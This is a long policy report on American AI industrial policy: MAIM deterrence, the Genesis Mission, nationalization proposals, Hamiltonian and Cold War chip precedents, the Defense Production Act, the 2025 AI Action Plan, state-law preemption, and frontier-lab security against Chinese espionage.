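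China would also have ways to stop the project. It could begin with espionage, then recruit insiders to tamper with training data or have hackers quietly degrade a training run. If that failed, it could attack the power and cooling systems of data centers or, in an extreme case, fire missiles at the data centers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues considered defense impractical. Putting data centers underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

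Since the United States and China could each sabotage the other's AI projects, neither could expect to finish a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They thought it already described relations between the two countries and could delay superintelligence. To keep the standoff stable, they proposed that governments make clear how they would respond to threatening projects, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that a rival would not attack facilities running ordinary consumer services.

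On this view, a Manhattan Project is especially dangerous because it makes an attempt at dominance obvious and concentrates it in one place. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed partly by Chinese nationals. Their chart of possible outcomes lists extreme escalation as the typical one. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that the United States could not assume it would have a substantial lead.

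The Commission had proposed only contracts and priority supplies, which could go to data centers all over the country. The desert compound is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan for a secure site, and he ended his chapter with "See you in the desert, friends." A dispersed program would be harder to destroy than a single compound, although hackers could still disrupt it.

The argument also applies to private companies. If China fears an American superintelligence, it has much the same reason to sabotage a private lab about to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues recognized this when they wrote that powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". Their objection therefore counts against racing for dominance more than against government involvement, and it also weakens the case for conservatives who want private labs to win the same race.

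Sabotage might not work well enough to deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but that attack slowed Iran's program without ending it. A government might accept similar delays if it thought it would gain permanent military superiority. An attack serious enough to stop an American project could also start a war, and that risk might deter China from trying.

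Although the three men rejected a Manhattan Project, they also dismissed a hands-off strategy as neither credible nor coherent, and they proposed a licensing system for selling advanced AI chips. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, rejected the race itself, calling it a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024).

### The Genesis Mission

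On November 24, 2025, Trump launched a different sort of program, the Genesis Mission, with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared it to the Apollo program.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention AGI. It directed the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories so that researchers could use them together. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in areas such as nuclear energy and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the system working on one of them. Companies would take part by agreement. The order did not merge the labs or give AI a DX rating, and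 the work could be funded only with money that Congress made available.

There was little new money at first. IFP reported that the department had awarded $320 million for the shared system and invited applications for another $294 million, mostly from its regular budget. The 2025 budget law provided $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Trump asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to support the mission, but the House signaled it would not include the extra money. At the same time, science agencies faced large budget cuts, according to *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026).

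IFP supported the mission but observed that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis had 26 challenges, many taken from existing research at the national laboratories. IFP urged the department to pick a few and set measurable targets so that Congress could judge whether the mission was working.

In July 2026 the administration expanded the Genesis Mission, announcing more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies for work ranging from childhood cancer to nuclear weapons components, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That was about a twentieth of what Chessen and Martell estimated one year of an Apollo-sized program would cost today. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported 297 projects and described their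 aim as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The new phrase brought the program's language closer to that of AGI forecasters, but the projects still applied AI to particular scientific problems.

Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the Genesis Mission, told Axios that the mission would last only if Congress provided more money for research and passed a bipartisan law to make it permanent (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In November he disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

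Genesis is a fairly traditional form of public support for science, and people can support it without believing in AGI. IFP noted that the Biden administration had planned a similar program. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to work with the department but remained free to build their own frontier models, so the government did not gain the control that Aschenbrenner had expected.

### Nationalization returns in 2026

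Government control became a more serious prospect in early 2026, during a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts that the dispute ended with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declaring the company a supply chain risk. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Palantir's Alex Karp all talked publicly about nationalization that spring. Thierer attributed some of the renewed interest to Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release.

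On June 5 Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes one proposal, a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic did not take part. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wanted the public to own half of each large AI company.

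Three days later Thierer published his essay against government control. He opposed both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. He wrote that broad taxes or generally applicable regulations would be a more sensible response to any worries about AI's effects. This was a notable concession from a longtime opponent of AI regulation, though he meant rules that apply across the economy.

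Soft nationalization would do little of what Aschenbrenner wanted. Shares would give the public part of the industry's profits, but they would not protect model weights from spies or put the military in charge of superintelligence. They could also make oversight harder, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if it delayed one of the company's models. If officials used their stake to influence what the company built, this would move toward the concentration of power that Ball fears.

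In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. The charge fits Trump's proposal better than it fits Ball or Thierer, who both opposed government control of AI. Nationalization also had supporters who did not trust the administration. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued for it from the left, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Aschenbrenner had made much the same comparison two years earlier, arguing that private chief executives should not command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal.

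## Hamilton and the Cold War as precedents for AI industrial policy

Conservatives who opposed nationalizing the AI labs could still want the government to finance power plants or give data centers priority for scarce equipment. Such measures are industrial policy, government action to build up a chosen industry, which many American conservatives have long considered a left-wing idea. Its supporters on the right reply that the country practiced industrial policy long before it had a free-market movement. They cite Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, and the military and space programs of the twentieth century.

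### Who uses the history

In May 2025, *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (Yu, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) collected proposals from FAI, IFP, the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation and American Compass, a conservative economic think tank. IFP announced the project in its newsletter, Statecraft, where it counted 27 policies and acknowledged that it tends to criticize tariffs while American Compass tends to like them.

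Kelvin Yu of FAI, who wrote the foreword, took his precedents mostly from wartime. He credited two public lenders, the War Finance Corporation and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, with spurring American industry in the two world wars. He also traced computer-controlled machine tools to joint research by the Air Force and MIT. Yu wanted the United States to copy China's seriousness about technology but not its methods, such as forcing foreign companies to share their technical knowledge.

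In American Compass' *When That's How It's Always Been Done Is a Winning Argument*, the group's chief economist, Oren Cass, traces American industrial policy from Hamilton to Ronald Reagan, who limited imports of Japanese cars and subsidized a research consortium for the semiconductor industry. A conservative donor had told Cass that America should not try to beat China by becoming more like China. Cass answers that industrial policy is American, and that its long history alongside the country's growth creates a "rebuttable presumption" in its favor, so opponents would have to show why the government should stay out. The ITR Foundation's *The Hamilton Approach to Economic Policy* gives a similar history, in which Republicans supported protective tariffs from Lincoln to Hoover and turned to free-market ideas only after the Second World War.

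Officials prefer to cite the great science projects as precedents. In a March 2025 letter to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, Trump cited the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the internet. Kratsios replied in July 2026 with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *A New Golden Age*. In it he praised Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report made the case for federal support of basic research, and EUV LLC, an industry consortium that used federal resources to improve the printing of computer chips. He also called for a return to "permissionless innovation", so he evidently sees no conflict between public support and light regulation.

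The tech right uses history more loosely. In one of the short statements printed in the Playbook, Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman now at Palantir, wrote that Xi Jinping fears the awakening of "the sleeping giant of American industry". The phrase recalls the Second World War but doesn't indicate which wartime policies to bring back.

### What Hamilton proposed

In January 1790 the House of Representatives asked Hamilton for a plan to make the United States independent of other nations for essential goods, especially military supplies. He delivered his Report on Manufactures in December 1791. *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"*, by the economist Douglas Irwin (2003), describes the report's proposals and what Congress did with them.

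Hamilton was answering the view, often associated with Adam Smith, that industry left to itself will find its most profitable uses. He replied that people stick to old habits and fear failure in untried businesses, and that newcomers must compete with rivals who have already perfected the trade and are subsidized by foreign governments. Economists later developed part of this reasoning into the infant-industry argument, which holds that a new industry needs protection until it can compete with mature foreign ones. An editor who introduced a reprint of Hamilton's *Report on Manufactures* observed that Hamilton never clearly formulated the argument himself.

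Hamilton thought "bounties", or production subsidies, were in some ways the best tool because they don't raise prices as tariffs do. He requested them for only five industries: coal, raw wool, sailcloth, cotton goods and glass. Cotton mills, for example, would receive one cent for each yard of cloth they made and another for each pound of American cotton they bought. He also proposed raising tariffs on just over twenty goods, mostly from 5% to 10%, and charging none on five raw materials. A public board would award prizes to inventors and help skilled workers immigrate. Because he expected people to worry about fraud and favoritism, he wanted the board to work in the open and expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

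Congress adopted nearly all the tariffs within five months but never seriously debated the general plan for bounties. James Madison thought that if Congress could spend money on anything it considered good for the general welfare, the federal government would no longer have limited powers. Thomas Jefferson conceded that bounties had sometimes helped to establish useful industries, but he found them "almost inseparable from abuse". Both men were more flexible about aid to the fishing industry. The House voted 38 to 21 to pay the owners of cod-fishing ships. Madison voted in favor after members replaced the word "bounty" with "allowance", reasoning that the payment only refunded a tax on salt.

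Conservatives who dislike subsidies can therefore also cite founders who shared their view. Cass's presumption also depends on industrial policy having contributed to American growth, which Phillip Magness disputes in a work published by the Cato Institute. According to Claremont McKenna College's summary, he finds little evidence that tariffs and subsidies caused nineteenth-century growth, and plenty of evidence that they encouraged companies to bribe and lobby Congress.

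Hamilton's reasoning fits the AI labs poorly. Cass quotes Hamilton's statement that "the public purse must supply the deficiency of private resource", but Hamilton was writing in a country short of capital. According to Kratsios, American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple the combined spending of government and universities. The leading American labs are also not an infant industry competing against mature foreign companies.

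Hamilton's reasoning fits some of the labs' suppliers better. In the Playbook, Ball proposes federal grants and guaranteed purchases for companies that mine and refine critical minerals. He argues that markets alone probably won't create an American supply, because China regularly pushes prices down when a Western competitor seems likely to emerge. Hamilton complained similarly about foreign bounties. His concern with military supplies also applies to minerals, since a government may want a domestic source even when imports are cheaper.

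Julius Krein, editor of the journal *American Affairs*, argues in another chapter that rich companies can also invest too little. They often demand returns far above what their capital costs them, so they pass up factories that would earn a modest profit. He wants a sovereign wealth fund with $50 billion of public money to draw private investors into such projects. His argument may explain why the country has too few factories, but it doesn't explain why AI would need the money, since Krein himself notes that competition in AI has driven software companies to make "previously unthinkable capital expenditures".

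### Apollo, Minuteman and the first chips

The early computer chip is a stronger precedent, because the government was the industry's main customer and records show how much it bought. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a paper for the RAND Corporation, describes how the government came to play that role. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit, a single piece of semiconductor containing several electronic components. He had no government funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force were paying for other ways to shrink electronics, and his device fit none of their programs. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor soon worked out how to manufacture such circuits in quantity.

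Private customers hesitated to adopt integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private buyer from every major semiconductor company, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for Apollo would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic credits the NASA and Air Force decisions with moving the chips into large-scale production, and gives figures for American shipments, though the government figures for the first three years are estimates.

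| Year | Government purchases ($ million) | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 312 | 37% |

The government's share fell even though it kept buying more, because private demand grew faster. According to NASA, the MIT team designing the Apollo computer had used about 60% of the world's available integrated circuits by 1963. The Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* says the Apollo computer eventually used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each. That comes to only $4 million to $6 million. By November 1965 Fairchild was selling a simple logic chip for 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Prices were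 dropping quickly, though this comparison exaggerates the fall because chips for spacecraft had to meet stricter standards than commercial ones.

Slomovic gives several reasons why government buying worked. High prices for the first chips made the business worth entering, and large orders let companies learn to make chips more cheaply. The military gave manufacturers detailed feedback and wanted a second supplier for each product, which spread technical knowledge among competitors. Slomovic could not establish whether the industry would have developed without this help, but thought the government might have sped up its development by only a few years.

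The same history offers much less support for subsidized research or secrecy. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that found almost none of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defense-sponsored projects. After inventing the transistor, Bell Labs worried that the military would classify it, so it told officials only a week before the public announcement.

The government's position in AI looks more like the one it held during a later chip program. By 1977 the government was buying only 12% of the semiconductors that American companies shipped, and many companies no longer wanted the military's specialized orders. In 1979 the Pentagon began a program to develop very fast chips for weapons. Its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The program met its first goal, a fivefold improvement over the best laboratory chips, but Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed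 out, partly because they feared security restrictions on their products.

An AI lab with millions of private customers could similarly refuse a federal contract with burdensome conditions. The government would have more influence as an early customer for unproven power technologies. Tim Fist of IFP writes in the Playbook that small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants have trouble raising money because nobody knows what they will cost or how long they will take. But large technology companies can now take the early-customer role that NASA had in 1962. Krein reports that several already invest in their own power generation.

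### The Defense Production Act

NASA's suppliers sold their chips willingly, but the Defense Production Act also lets the president require companies to sell. Congress passed the act during the Korean War with seven titles. Four of them, which let the president requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer credit, lapsed in 1953, according to Nicastro's (2024) testimony for the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains the three that remain.

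Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, lets the government make a company accept a contract and fill it before other orders. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI falls under this title. Fist would use Title I to move data centers' orders for gas turbines and transformers to the front of the line, so other customers, such as an electric utility replacing old equipment, would wait longer.

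Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments, and subsidies. Ball would use it for minerals, while Fist would use it to lend money for new power plants serving AI data centers, on the condition that the AI companies protect their technology against sophisticated attackers. Fist argues that labs racing one another underinvest in security because a lab that spends enough on it may fall behind. Unlike Hamilton's case for subsidies, this reasoning applies even to companies with plenty of capital.

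The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* describes two powers in Title VII that are relevant to AI. The president can investigate the condition of an industry and approve voluntary agreements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law. Biden relied on the act's information-gathering powers when he required AI developers to report on their models. Voluntary agreements could allow rival labs to share safety information, which Hammond proposed in 2023.

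In practice, the act's limits depend heavily on what a president considers national defense. Biden used Title III for clean energy, over the objections of some members of Congress, and Trump used it for natural gas in April 2026. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, the legal scholar Dan Farber (2026) joked that a truly socialist president should read the act carefully. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

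Hamilton wanted his board to close after three years unless Congress renewed it. The Defense Production Act also has an expiry date, but Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, yet the administration was still announcing awards in October. In April a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under that bill, competition with China over AI would not be enough by itself to justify using Title I, although the president could declare an emergency.

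### Favoritism and failure

Free-market conservatives think politics will always influence how this kind of discretion is used. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing industries they like.

His side's best evidence comes from the weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in 2025 without further instructions in the law. In October the administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline backed by Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican in a toss-up race, who attended the announcement. It also announced up to $50 million for power lines at an event in Virginia with another potentially vulnerable Republican. Vice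 President JD Vance promised help for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for the party's Senate candidate. The timing doesn't prove that politics decided the awards, since Trump had declared gas and grid equipment essential to defense months earlier. But the law gave officials nearly complete freedom to choose the projects, and a fund for AI infrastructure written the same way would also tempt officials to choose projects that help their party's candidates.

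In the Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), Jon Decker, who runs the free-market group American Commitment, cites the solar company Solyndra and the electric-car maker Fisker, which both failed after receiving federal support. Two failures are weak evidence against a lending program without a count of its successes, and private investors also back companies that fail. The examples also fit poorly with Decker's main criticism, which is that Anthropic supports disclosure laws and chip export controls, because those are restrictions rather than subsidies.

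Public ownership also risks "state corporatism", the growing entanglement of government and private companies that *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack* (Lincicome, 2026) warns against. Reason's *As D.C. embraces state economic control, a hopeful project seeks to restore* (2026) reports that the federal government already held shares in 35 companies by October. Competitors of those companies have reason to wonder whether regulators will treat both sides equally.

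The chip purchases of the 1960s avoided some of these problems because NASA and the Air Force needed the product themselves. If the circuits had failed, the spacecraft and missiles might have failed too. An official who lends a favored power company public money for a plant does not depend on it in the same way, and may have left office before anyone knows whether it was worth building.

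## Deregulation and state action in the AI Action Plan of 2025

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which included the reporting duties that Hammond had supported. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed three days later, he credited American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan (Benton Institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*).

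### What FAI asked for

Officials invited public comments on the plan. The Foundation for American Innovation opened its filing much as a libertarian might have, crediting America's success on the internet to farsighted laws that let companies commercialize it. It then gave three reasons why AI is different: competition from China, AI's dependence on power plants and factories, and AGI. The United States had no serious rival when the internet took off, and the government regulates power plants and factories far more heavily than software.

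FAI cited forecasts that a weaker form of AGI, able to replace much of the work people do at a computer, could emerge as early as 2026. Strong AGI, which would include robots able to assemble a car from written instructions, would follow in 2030. Because experts disagree about how soon the dangers will come and how serious they are, FAI wanted policies "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios".

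Some of FAI's requests would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2026 or decades later. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls had only two Mandarin speakers in-house, and FAI wanted about $25 million a year for five years to modernize it. Other requests make sense mainly if AGI is close. FAI wanted national security exemptions from the Endangered Species Act and other environmental laws, emergency powers to build secure data centers for the Pentagon, and "Special Compute Zones" on federal land for clusters of at least five gigawatts. If demand for AI then fell short of expectations, the country would have set aside environmental protections for data centers it didn't need.

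FAI also asked Trump to restore a requirement from the order he had just revoked, under which companies developing potentially dangerous general-purpose models had to disclose information to the government. FAI wanted to replace Biden's computation threshold with tests of what models can do, so that only models well ahead of existing ones would be covered. This would keep the requirement from becoming outdated, as a fixed threshold would. But a developer may not know how capable a model will be until after training it, so the tests would work better for reporting finished models than for warning officials in advance.

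FAI proposed a round-the-clock "AI Operations Center," coordinated by the National Security Council staff, to follow developments at the labs. The center would use the Defense Production Act to get information from companies, as Biden had.

FAI also worried that AI lawyers could overwhelm the courts, AI-designed drugs the clinical trial system, and AI-written comments the agencies that write rules. It thought the government could manage this only by adopting AI as fast as the private sector did, so it wanted fewer approvals for federal AI projects. It also wanted a review of how cheap, automated enforcement might lead to mass surveillance.

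### What the administration adopted

The White House published its 28-page AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, described the plan in *The AI Action Plan* (2025) as an executive-led strategy that relied very little on Congress.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) matches many of FAI's requests on construction and science. Under the plan, the administration would speed environmental reviews for data centers, open federal land for their construction, pay for automated laboratories and help retrain workers displaced by AI. It would also explore ways to verify the location of exported chips, but the plan does not adopt FAI's proposal to control exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. Officials also heard from companies, universities and many other groups, so these similarities don't show that FAI persuaded anyone.

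FAI had less success with its proposals for monitoring American labs. The plan has the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, but it creates no operations center and does not require developers to disclose anything. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, but not on American ones.

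FAI had also urged the government to "zealously defend" AI companies' right to train models on copyrighted material. The plan does not mention the subject. A senior official explained that the issue was already before the courts and beyond the scope of executive action, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation*.

### Sorting the recommendations

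The plan contains 103 bulleted recommendations. The table counts each one once, by the main effect it would have on people outside the federal government. "Remove obstacles" includes loosening, speeding up or challenging rules. "Protect" means helping companies resist attack or theft. "Fund or build" includes money, research, training, data and land. "Restrict" includes bans, requirements, export controls, and conditions on funding or contracts. The last row holds recommendations about the government's own use of AI and those that call only for studies, tests, standards, meetings or diplomacy.

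| Kind of action | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove obstacles | 13 | Exclude data-center projects with little environmental effect from full review |
| Protect | 6 | Help AI developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders |
| Fund or build | 31 | Invest in automated laboratories |
| Restrict | 12 | Make federally funded research institutions use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers |
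| None of these | 41 | Give federal employees access to language models |

Several recommendations fit more than one row. Opening federal land, for instance, counts here as providing something, but it also removes an obstacle. If such cases were moved, "fund or build" would still be well ahead of the other three kinds.

*Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes "a clear deregulatory stance" in the plan's first section. That description is fair even though only about one recommendation in eight removes an obstacle, because the recommendations differ greatly in scope. One would have every federal agency look for rules that unnecessarily hinder AI and revise or repeal them, while another proposes a hackathon.

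The restrictions also fall mostly on people other than AI developers. Seven of the 12 concern export controls and similar protections abroad. The other five would apply to researchers and institutions with federal funding, power plant owners, suppliers of data-center equipment, and companies that sell language models to the government. The last group would have to show that their models were free of "top-down ideological bias". None of the 12 would stop an American lab from training a model or releasing it to the American public. So in 2025 the administration could favor a good deal of state action without adopting the kind of precautionary rule that the tech right most opposed.

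### Ball's account of the drafting

None of the recommendations mentions AGI, although Ball, their main drafter, expected it. He explained to The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that he had written both for people in Washington in 2025, most of whom did not share his expectations, and for the same people in the near future, once they had become more convinced that AGI was coming. He hoped they would then reread the plan and understand it differently.

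Ball's example was a recommendation that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. He said it obliquely referred to the military commandeering the country's data centers and linking them together, which he compared to Aschenbrenner's ideas. He thought the mundane wording had kept people from noticing. But the text mentions only agreements, and an official who had never heard of AGI could read it as ordinary war planning.

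Ball was speaking almost a year after the plan was published, when senior officials had become alarmed about powerful models, so he had some reason to present it as farsighted. His account is still believable, because he was already forecasting superintelligence in 2025 and the plan warns that frontier models may soon pose new risks involving cyberattacks and biological weapons.

He also wished he had been more explicit that the plan was about general-purpose agents able to do many kinds of work, and he thought the plan read like three dozen separate objectives without a common strategy. He ran out of time for case studies on hospital records and veterans' health care.

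The plan also said little about how to govern AI. Ball said this was because the subject was hard to win support for inside the administration, and because he thought it belonged in legislation, while the plan covered only what the executive branch could do. He regretted leaving out advice for the moment when "things will get scary", including how not to panic.

Ball estimated that the government had completed 30% to 40% of the plan after 11 months. He praised the career officials and junior appointees carrying it out, but said cabinet secretaries do not consult a strategy document when a new model frightens them. He thought they had first ignored the risks, then overreacted to them, and were now rediscovering some of the plan's ideas, such as building up technical expertise at CAISI.

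A drawback of the drafting strategy was that readers who didn't expect AGI could support the plan without preparing for AGI, and Ball's hints were little help to them when they changed their minds.

### The attempts to override state laws

In the weeks before the plan appeared, Congress considered a much blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans had put into their main tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it after Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, failed to advance a compromise, Construction Dive reported.

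The ten-year moratorium would have lasted until 2035, about five years after the date FAI had forecast for strong AGI in its filing. States could not have responded to whatever happened in between unless Congress changed the law. FAI had not asked for preemption (federal law overriding state law) in that filing.

The plan took a milder approach. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. But it warned against interfering with "states' rights to pass prudent laws". *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans in Congress were again circulating preemption language by November.

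Trump acted without Congress on December 11, 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ordered the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" laws, and states with such laws would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

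The order protected state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but only in the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. It did not protect those laws from the task force.

The federal government's legal authority to override state AI laws was uncertain. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president cannot eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Butler's group replied that the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

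Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Congress moved slowly. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

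In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to provide "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. As of December 4, none of the three main bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable shift. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so broad preemption looks less likely than it did a year ago. For now, no federal statute overrides the states' AI laws.

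### Deregulation or federal power

For an AI company, preemption without a federal replacement is deregulation, because the company has fewer rules to follow. In his order, Trump argued for preemption on the usual conservative grounds that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that one state's law can affect business in all the others. He also objected to Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" because he thought it could force models to give false answers.

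For a state legislature, the same policy is an exercise of federal power, because Washington would be using lawsuits and broadband money to discourage elected lawmakers from passing laws that Congress has not forbidden. Madison's objection to Hamilton's bounties also applies to this kind of pressure. The count of the plan's recommendations treats the two aimed at state AI laws as removing obstacles. Counting them as restrictions on the states instead would give 14 restrictions and 11 removals.

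Republicans in Congress disagree about how much freedom states should have to regulate AI. Cruz and Obernolte worked on preempting state laws, while Celeste Maloy, a House Republican, is backing the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would let stronger state laws stand.

Ball supports a federal law, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that many advocates of preemption attack the wrong state laws. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, but Ball doesn't consider these a patchwork because he finds their language on transparency "remarkably similar". He does see a patchwork in the hundreds of state laws on deepfakes, and in rules on pricing algorithms and consumer protection.

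His criticism applies well to the original FRONTIER Act. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are largely the areas where the bill would have stopped states from adding obligations. But the bill would have preserved state rules for businesses and people who use AI, and many of the laws Ball considers a burden regulate those users.

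Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. If the standard replaced every state's rules, companies would have one set of requirements instead of several, but it still would not be simple deregulation, because a federal agency would gain new authority over AI developers. Conservatives who fear that regulators will expand their powers would have to decide whether they prefer one powerful regulator to several weaker ones.

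## Protecting frontier labs from Chinese espionage

The AI Action Plan recommended that the government help AI developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. Conservatives who distrust regulators can accept this more easily than a federal disclosure standard, because catching foreign spies is one of the oldest jobs of government. China could take several things from an AI lab, and each needs a different defense.

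### What China could take

Model weights are the most obvious target, since a thief who copies them avoids the whole cost of training.

Training methods are harder to guard, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reported that researchers at the labs generally believe a single insight could make training ten times more efficient. One expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

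A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by asking the model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Developers routinely use it legitimately, but the American labs object when Chinese companies do it through false accounts, in breach of the terms of use.

Theft would matter most once a model can do AI research, because the thief could use the copy to build its successor. Harris and Harris argue that when a rival steals the weights, the lab loses its lead in training and may fall behind, since the rival also has its own discoveries and an unspent budget. They describe a scenario in which Chinese spies watch an American lab approach superintelligence, copy its work, quietly sabotage the lab and let Chinese companies complete the development. If they are right, an American lab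 that puts speed ahead of security is partly advancing China's AI development.

Even then, the theft might not be decisive. Harris and Harris acknowledge that a country with more computing power could get better results from the same weights. A stolen model also becomes outdated if the original developer keeps making better ones. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore treat the theft as a serious commercial crime, but anyone who expects AI to automate AI research within a few years has reason to fear that the victim will never recover its lead.

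### The RAND security levels

Discussions of lab security mostly use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. A summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack, by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

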